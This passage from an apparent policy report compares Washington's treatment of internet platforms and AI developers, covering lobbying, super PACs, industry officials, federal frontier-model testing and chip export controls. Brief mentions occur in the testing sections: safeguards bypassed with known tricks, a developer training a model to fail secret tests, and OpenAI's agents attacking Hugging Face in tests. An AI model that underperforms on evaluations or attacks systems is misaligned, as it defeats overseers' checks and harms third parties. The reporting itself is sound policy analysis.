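| 2014 | $16.8 million | $9.3 million |
| 2015 | $16.7 million | $9.9 million |
| 2016 | $15.4 million | $8.7 million |

In 2017 Google spent more on lobbying than any other company in the country, a first for the technology industry, as Fortune (2018) reported.

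These figures suggest that lobbying did not create Washington's deference to platforms. The Clinton White House adopted its hands-off policy a year before Google existed, and Facebook had been open to the public for more than two years before it had a lobbyist. Google's lobbying spending grew by 70 percent in 2012, while the FTC was investigating its search business, and Facebook's nearly tripled in the year after it agreed to its first privacy settlement. According to MapLight, technology companies commonly avoid spending much on influence until regulators start looking at them.

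Lobbying may still help to explain why the deference lasted. Facebook's 2012 lobbying filings listed Senator Rockefeller's Do Not Track bill and the talks meant to settle the same question, and neither produced a rule. Consumer Watchdog said the two companies' spending may have helped them escape harsher treatment. But it also suggested that some of the money went on explaining the technology to officials who did not understand it.

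### Lobbying by AI developers

Frontier developers started lobbying sooner. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent a little over $250,000 on federal lobbying, while Meta spent about $19 million. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* gives the 2025 totals for the two start-ups, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives those for Meta and Nvidia, and *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives the 2026 figures.

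| Company | 2024 | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $24.4 million | $26.3 million | $6.0 million |
| Nvidia | $0.6 million | $4.9 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $0.7 million | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.8 million | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). OpenAI spent about six times as much in half a year as Facebook did in all of 2010, when about as much time had passed since Facebook's public launch as has now passed since ChatGPT's.

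The gap looks smaller relative to the companies' revenue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's stock market filing, that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent about 0.02 percent of that on lobbying over the same six months, compared with about 0.03 percent of revenue for Google in 2012.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23 percent more on lobbying from July to September than in the previous three months, and 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026). POGO, a watchdog group, puts their combined total for the quarter at $7.5 million, but it seems to count more than the companies' own reports do, so the figure can't be compared directly with the table. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs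 talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Meta, a company from the platform era, therefore still has the largest lobbying budget among AI developers.

OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted about 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2022, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. It counted 648 in 2024, and *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) links that figure to companies' doubts about what rules were coming. The advocacy group Public Citizen, which counted differently, found 272 clients in 2022 and 566 in 2023, according to The Hill.

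The number of federal lobbyists working on AI has grown similarly, from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025, or 26 percent of all those registered, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Most of them also lobby on other subjects, and a lobbyist who mentions data centres once counts as much as one who works only on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) found that established firms now share the work with a few rising boutique firms. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

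### What the lobbying bought

In 2024, lawmakers and lobbyists said the industry's campaign of slide shows and briefing papers was working, citing the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI, ABC News reported. That lack of movement is weak evidence that the campaign worked, because Congress also failed to pass a privacy law in years when Facebook had hardly any lobbyists, and it fails to pass most bills on most subjects.

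*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* makes a somewhat better case. It notes that Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the ten biggest technology lobbyists and all opposed state regulation of AI, and that Trump then signed an order against state AI laws. But Trump had called for less AI regulation since his first week back in office, so he may have needed little persuading.

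Anthropic is a counterexample. In 2026 it faced the harshest federal action any frontier developer has faced, despite record lobbying spending and direct access to the relevant department. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, and that its lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department to discuss export controls, among other subjects. Some of those meetings may have been attempts to get the June restriction on its models lifted.

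Anthropic also complicates the totals because it was asking Congress for mandatory testing that year. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which can't be right if Anthropic's lobbying matched its public position. The filings don't show whether it did. They show that the two start-ups lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence contracts, but not how much they spent on each or which side they took, so readers can't separate money spent seeking a Pentagon contract from money spent opposing a safety law.

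### Super PACs

Internet platforms spent far less on elections than the AI industry has, partly because super PACs became legal only in 2010, halfway through the platform era. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Facebook set up an ordinary political committee, which can make only small donations to candidates, in the autumn of 2011 and raised $175,000 through it in 2012, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In the 2016 election cycle the committee spent $675,628 and bought no advertising of its own for or against candidates, according to records in ProPublica's *Facebook Inc. PAC*. Zuckerberg also helped found a group in 2013 that paid for political advertisements, but it focused on immigration.

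The AI industry modelled its election spending on that of cryptocurrency companies. In 2024 their super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars to punish candidates who favoured strict rules and reward friendly ones in both parties. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes how two AI industry networks followed Fairshake's example.

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

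The rival network, Public First, started a few months later and favours stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the same network, according to Earle's (2026) New York Post story, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. Even so, the donations may let the group spend more on campaigns, because they can pay for its other work and free up other donors' money.

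The two networks' biggest fight was over a Manhattan seat in Congress, where Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary. According to Sledge's analysis of federal records, the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Stan gives figures of more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him, a slightly higher total than Sledge's. Bores lost, although by Stan's figures the AI money supporting him was nearly twice the amount opposing him.

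That result does not look like a vote against AI regulation, since the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), although as the losing candidate he had reason to emphasize the positive. The race could still have discouraged other legislators, who learned that writing an AI safety bill can bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising. They also learned that it can bring even more money in support, which nobody offered the legislators who wrote privacy bills in 2012.

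### The November results

The industry's main network became much more cautious after June. Sledge found that by late October the AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Bot Mutiny reports that it had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that one watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules.

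Molly White, a writer who tracks election spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries and usually adds the two together, gives the most detailed account of the results. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the total at $250 million. Cryptocurrency groups spent $170 million of that, and AI groups spent the remaining $80 million or so across 68 House and Senate seats.

Combined figures for the AI and cryptocurrency industries make the AI industry's defeat look larger than it was. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that, by the morning after the vote, the side they backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner, at a cost of $74.7 million. But cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million of that on a single Senate race in Ohio. The AI spending that White lists for the lost races totals only about $7 million.

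| Race | AI money, by White's figures | Outcome for the side it backed |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Lost in November |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
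| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from a group that wants stronger AI rules | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Won |
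| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, from Public First | Won |

The table offers little evidence about AI because many of the losing candidates were Republicans. Democrats took control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), so Republicans in close races were likely to lose however the money backing them was spent. The candidate backed in Alabama by Public First, which wants more regulation, lost for the same reason as the one Leading the Future backed in South Carolina. In a poll shortly before the election, less than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote, according to Hashim and colleagues.

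Local anger over data centres did have some effect. Stan writes that in South Carolina the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and that voters around the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Voters who dislike data centres do not necessarily want safety tests on frontier models, but members of Congress may not make that distinction when they look at the results.

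The groups described the elections in ways that suited them. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" but said little about Bores or Alabama. Hashim and colleagues report that before the vote, industry-backed groups had argued that AI would not move many votes and that safety groups were preparing to claim victories they hadn't caused. If that is right, the industry is less to blame for its losses, but its own advertisements about AI were probably a poor investment. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

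Claims about win rates deserve particular suspicion, because a group can raise its rate by backing favourites. Fairshake's spokesman said its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White found that the group won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's preference for safe seats would inflate its win rate in the same way. Spending on sure winners may still earn goodwill from new members of Congress, but nobody can tell how much that goodwill matters until there is a vote.

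### Officials from industry

The best-known exchange of staff between government and industry in the platform era was between the Obama administration and Google. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, joined the president's council of science advisers in 2009. Megan Smith, a Google vice president, became the government's chief technology officer in 2014, and Michelle Lee, who had run Google's patent work, went on to run the patent office. The Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, counted roughly 250 moves in either direction between government and Google or firms connected with it. Google's rival Oracle helped pay for that research, and the count includes many people who had nothing to do with internet policy.

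One of these officials, Andrew McLaughlin, did break the rules. He had been Google's head of global public policy before he became deputy chief technology officer in 2009, and an ethics pledge barred him from dealing with Google on official business. In February 2010 Google Buzz made some of his email contacts public, including people at Google. Consumer Watchdog asked for his emails, and the White House reprimanded him that May.

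Google's former staff mostly advised on technology or ran programmes, but David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was in charge of AI policy from January 2025 while he remained a partner in his investment firm. The White House gave him waivers from conflict of interest rules. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still held stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied using the job to enrich himself.

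Other investors worked alongside him. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to become a White House adviser on AI, and Michael Kratsios came from Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, to run the White House science office. Scott Kupor, who now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, was the managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's two founders gave $50 million to a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules while a former colleague was advising the president on whether to regulate AI. Kupor may simply believe that rigid laws go out of date, as do many people with no financial stake in AI.

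Some executives hold government seats while remaining at their companies. In 2026 Trump appointed Zuckerberg, Andreessen, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Oracle's Larry Ellison to an advisory council, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The announcement came hours after the jury verdicts against Meta over harm to children. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, also reports that the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety that July. If that is accurate, it is among the clearest examples of executives gaining protection through their access to government, although avoiding testimony is a smaller benefit than avoiding a law.

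The early AI Safety Institute drew on a different part of the industry. Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety in April 2024. He had worked at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and helped oversee Anthropic as a trustee. He was known for thinking that AI might well end in catastrophe. Some staff at the institute's parent agency reportedly objected to his appointment over his links to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on that danger. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic, as did Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser. Sacks has cited such hiring as evidence that Anthropic was attempting regulatory capture of its own.

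Sacks and Christiano both came to government with friends and former employers in AI, but Sacks wanted less regulation and Christiano wanted more scrutiny, so an industry background alone predicts little about an official's views. Their powers also differed greatly, since Christiano's institute could test a model only if the developer agreed and could not stop a release, while Sacks could shape orders that bound the whole executive branch. Few places outside the industry teach people about AI, so officials who understand it will often have worked there. A rule against hiring them would make the government more dependent on what companies choose to explain.

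### The order that Trump did not sign in May

By May 2026 Sacks had left his White House post. The administration had drafted an order on frontier models, largely because of Anthropic's Mythos. The draft invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days instead, according to a client note from the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

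Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of the order. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the decision reportedly followed calls to Trump from Sacks and other technology leaders. Officials told Lawfare that Sacks had raised the fear of licensing.

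Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a revised order in private that cut the 90 days to 30. The only other notable change, according to BGR, was that the commerce secretary gained a formal part in the consultations. The rest was much the same as the draft. The government would still decide which models counted as "covered frontier models" and choose with the developer which partners got early access, although the industry had complained about both.

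Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the lobbying firm BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period "a minor win" for the industry. He said Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". Cooksey's clients may like to hear that there is still something to lobby for, but his reading fits the two texts.

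The episode is good evidence that Sacks had access to the president. He reportedly reached Trump on the day of the planned signing, after leaving his White House post, and the signing did not happen. Few of the people who wanted a stronger order could have done the same. The episode is weaker evidence that Sacks stopped the signing, because the accounts come from unnamed officials, some of whom may have wanted to blame him for a decision Trump would have made anyway.

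The change from 90 days to 30 is better evidence of industry influence than the phone call, because anyone can compare the drafts. Companies had asked for a shorter period and got one soon after their allies called, so the call and the change are probably connected. But the companies had wanted 14 days, and they failed to change the parts of the order that gave officials the most control.

The draft that Trump refused to sign was also voluntary. Officials had decided not to require anything of developers before Sacks called, so his call can't explain that decision. Earlier lobbying or Sacks's influence while he was still in office might explain it, but so might the president's own views or the fear of falling behind China. Distinguishing between these explanations would require internal White House memos and earlier drafts, none of which are public for most of the decisions in this period.

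## Government expertise and the testing of frontier models

A small federal team had been testing frontier models for almost two years when Trump signed his June 2026 order on them. No federal agency did anything similar with search engines or social networks in the platform era.

### What officials could find out about platforms

Congress gave up some of its own expertise in September 1995, when its Office of Technology Assessment closed a little over four months before Section 230 became law. Congress had founded the office in 1972 to study new technologies for its members. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and the office published about 750 studies. Republicans won Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, and they ended the office's funding the next year, when it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $22 million.

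Keeping the office open might not have changed much. The office only gave advice, many of its studies took more than a year, and it could not make a company open its systems. Congress's audit office, the GAO, began similar studies in 2002 and expanded that work in 2019.

The FTC could demand documents from companies, but it had few people who understood the technology. It appointed its first chief technologist in 2010 and still had about five full-time technologists in 2019. It usually learned what platforms were doing from the companies, journalists or academics. Jonathan Mayer, then a graduate student, found the Safari tracking that led to Google's $22.5 million penalty.

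Google's Street View project is an example of what could go wrong. For about three years, its cars recorded data from home wireless networks as they drove past, including emails and passwords. In May 2010, after a German regulator asked to examine the data, Google admitted that it had collected such information. The FTC closed its inquiry that October, relying partly on Google's assurance that it would not use the data. In 2012 the Federal Communications Commission reported that an engineer had deliberately written the software to collect the data and had told colleagues about it. The commission fined Google $25,000 for obstructing its investigation.

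### The 2023 reporting duty

Biden's October 2023 executive order tried to get information about AI earlier. Most of it gave tasks to federal agencies, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to government. The main exception was a reporting requirement based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests.

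The number 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and an operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. On 20,000 of the best AI chips of 2023, running at a realistic 40 percent of their top speed, this would take almost five months. By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about a fifth as many operations as the threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

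A company can calculate this figure before training starts, so it knows whether the rule will apply. But the figure measures the scale of training rather than the danger of the resulting model, and Newsom objected to SB 1047 on the same grounds. The order partly allowed for this by setting a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

The duty gave officials information but no power to test a model themselves or stop its release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, before the department had finished the rule, and the government lost its only binding claim to developers' test results. The California and New York laws and the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold.

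### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and cannot punish developers.

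The institute therefore needed the companies' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major models before and after release. That autumn its staff and their British counterparts tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for skills in biology, hacking and software development. They also found that publicly known tricks got around the model's safeguards in most cases, and they published the results.

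The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", but the institute's guidance had always been voluntary. NBC News reported that the centre's new priorities included possible foreign influence through AI systems. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie expected the core mission to continue under the new name.

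MacKenzie was mostly right about the testing. In 2025 federal testers at CAISI found two flaws that OpenAI did not know about in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with other techniques to take over systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. In the Street View case, by contrast, the government had relied on what Google told it. In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

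The centre is very small for this job. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Even before adjusting for inflation, its budget is less than half of what Congress spent on the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

It has also struggled to keep a leader. The AI researcher Collin Burns was director for four days in April 2026. In an August letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, wrote that many people blamed Burns's departure on the administration's hostility towards his former employer. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now does the job in addition to his own.

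On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, a phrase the Commerce Department used in 2025 (NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

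### The June 2026 order, step by step

The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under the final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process works like this:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber tasks. They also set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
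2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify. The NSA's director decides, after consulting White House officials and the cybersecurity agency.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
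5. The developer then releases the model more widely. The order doesn't specify how long the partners should have it first.

The NSA is a sensible choice for judging models' hacking skills because it employs some of the government's best hackers. But it also has its own uses for a model that finds weaknesses in foreign computers, so it may not always want what is best for public safety. In August 2026, its deputy director would not name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

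Ropes & Gray points out that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify. The public also gets no chance to comment on the criteria, though it normally would on a federal standard. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to fail them and an attacker could learn which skills officials fear most. Those reasons apply much less to the procedure or the list of participating companies.

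The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". This concession is smaller than it looks. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licence without a statute, and that the order did not invoke one. The clause also limits only what that section authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

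*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the classified tests are a sounder basis for reviewing models than Biden's order because they can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The tests do measure ability more directly than a count of operations. But Trump's order doesn't require developers to take part, whereas Biden's required them to report. A reliable system would need both good tests and mandatory participation.

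| | Biden's order (October 2023) | Testing agreements (from August 2024) | Trump's order (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Access for its own tests | Access for up to 30 days before trusted partners |
| Which models | Those above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | Those the developer agrees to share | Those above a classified score for cyber skills |
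| Can a developer refuse? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the public learns | Nothing directly | Some results, until June 2026 | Nothing directly |

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework with developers, and the White House said they met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But people familiar with the plans told Semafor that those companies had not seen the details of the final version before a White House briefing on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* also reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way.

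The order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Sources said there was no plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Nobody outside the process could tell whether allied governments might count as trusted partners.

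The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by mid-October, when Conner listed the questions it left open. The framework apparently remained unreleased in early December. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, asked four agencies for the text in August and sued them in September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that new frontier models are already going through the secret review.

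The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that a hidden evaluation doesn't help outsiders understand what went wrong with a model. The secrecy also hurts smaller developers. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

Little is publicly known about how officials have used the framework. They have apparently not publicly named any model as a covered frontier model. The best-documented review, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, took place in June and July, before the framework existed. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI cooperated but did not want such reviews to become normal practice. The Commerce Department had reviewed top models from three companies by October, but Curi's sources did not reveal what it found or whether any model changed as a result.

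### CAISSI and the White House

The government had become more secretive about its tests before the framework was finished. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Khanna asked Lutnick why the centre had also stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's own AI Action Plan had recommended that research, so the pause was probably not meant only to protect American companies from criticism.

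The White House then became more closely involved with CAISSI. On 8 November the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, cited two anonymous former officials as saying that CAISSI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, The Information had reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, under science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. That account came from a current White House official, so the two reports support each other. In about April, the month Burns lost his job, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

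Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Neither has clearly happened yet. The centre has $10 million a year and would benefit from more.

CAISI never had a court's independence, because the commerce secretary oversees it and the president can dismiss the secretary. The new arrangement mainly brings the people who run the tests closer to the people who negotiate with the companies. Officials could be tempted to soften a bad result for a friendly developer, or to exaggerate one for a developer they dislike. The administration's long fight with Anthropic makes exaggeration as real a danger as softening.

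Publishing results would be the best protection against both, because other researchers could check them. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars, share the data and set national standards. CAISSI still publishes some material. On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much a model improves what a person can do ("uplift"). Outsiders can use such a guide to judge the government's methods, but they need the results to know whether a particular model is dangerous.

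### Can officials use what they learn?

The government can now learn things about frontier models that it never learned about platforms. Its staff can try to make a model attack a network before the model's public release, and they have found flaws that the developer missed. This is partly because models are easier to test in advance than social networks. But officials also had to hire people who could do the testing and persuade companies to give them access, which they never seriously attempted with Facebook or Google.

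This access depends on the companies' consent, although developers may feel they have little choice after what happened to Anthropic in June. It also comes late in a model's development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, and a review that begins up to 30 days before release to partners could easily miss such an incident. The NSA tests only cyber skills, which leaves biology and loss of control to CAISI's small staff.

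Officials know much less about what chatbots do to the people who use them. The companies hold the evidence in millions of private conversations, much as Facebook held evidence about Instagram's effects on teenagers in its internal research until an employee, Frances Haugen, leaked it in 2021. Testing a model before release can't replace that information. The FTC still has to get it by sending companies the same kind of written demands it used in the platform era.

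Officials can detect a dangerous capability or flaw through testing more easily than they can act on it. Neither the June order nor the testing agreements let them stop a release or require a developer to fix a flaw. They can ask for a delay, as they did with GPT-5.6. If the developer refuses, officials must find another law that applies and may have to use it quickly. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a clear emergency power, but Congress has not passed it.

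Congress is also badly placed to judge whether such a power is necessary. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for basic information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. In the platform era, neither Congress nor the executive branch knew much about how the companies' systems worked. By late 2026 the executive branch knew a good deal more. Congress, which would have to write any binding rules, had no comparable testing staff and could not read the framework, which the White House had already explained to Nvidia.

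## Chip export controls and other national security powers

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, faces stricter standing rules than any company that builds frontier models. Since October 2022 it has needed the US government's permission to sell its best products to China. These export controls are the usual counterexample to the claim that the government leaves the AI industry alone.

### How a chip licence works

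The controls come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends mainly on how powerful the chip is and where it is going. BIS measures power by a figure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100, a leading chip from 2020, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 312 × 16 = 4,992. This is above the original limit of 4,800 for China.

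A company whose chip exceeds the limit applies to BIS for a licence, and BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Deliberately exporting without a licence is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Otherwise they would not cover most of Nvidia's products, which come from Taiwan.

### Rules and workarounds, 2022 to 2025

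The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that met a computing performance threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data condition, lowered the performance threshold for many chips, and extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose total processing performance of 2,368 was just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400.

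Nvidia designed the A800 and H20 around the export rule, and both chips were legal. A published numerical threshold can be avoided in this way, but it is also fair because companies know exactly what the rule is. Frontier developers complained in 2026 that they had no such threshold.

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, most other countries would have faced limits, and China would have stayed cut off. The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote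 Access* (2026). That looks like a retreat under industry pressure, although the allies' objections may have mattered as much as Nvidia's.

### A share of the revenue

The administration was not consistently lenient. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. Officials reversed that decision in July. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. He told reporters he had first asked for 20 percent. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent.

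A licence is supposed to depend on whether a sale endangers national security, and a payment to the Treasury does not reduce that danger. The payment therefore could not justify selling the H20 in August if it had been too dangerous to sell in April, and Nvidia should not have had to pay if the chip was safe. Lawyers also pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a 2018 law forbids fees for licence applications. In January 2026 the administration tried to avoid the problem by collecting the 25 percent as a tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China.

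The arrangement did not produce income for long. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

### The data centre rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that supplies a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. One H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, compared with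 the tens of thousands of chips that developers use to train frontier models.

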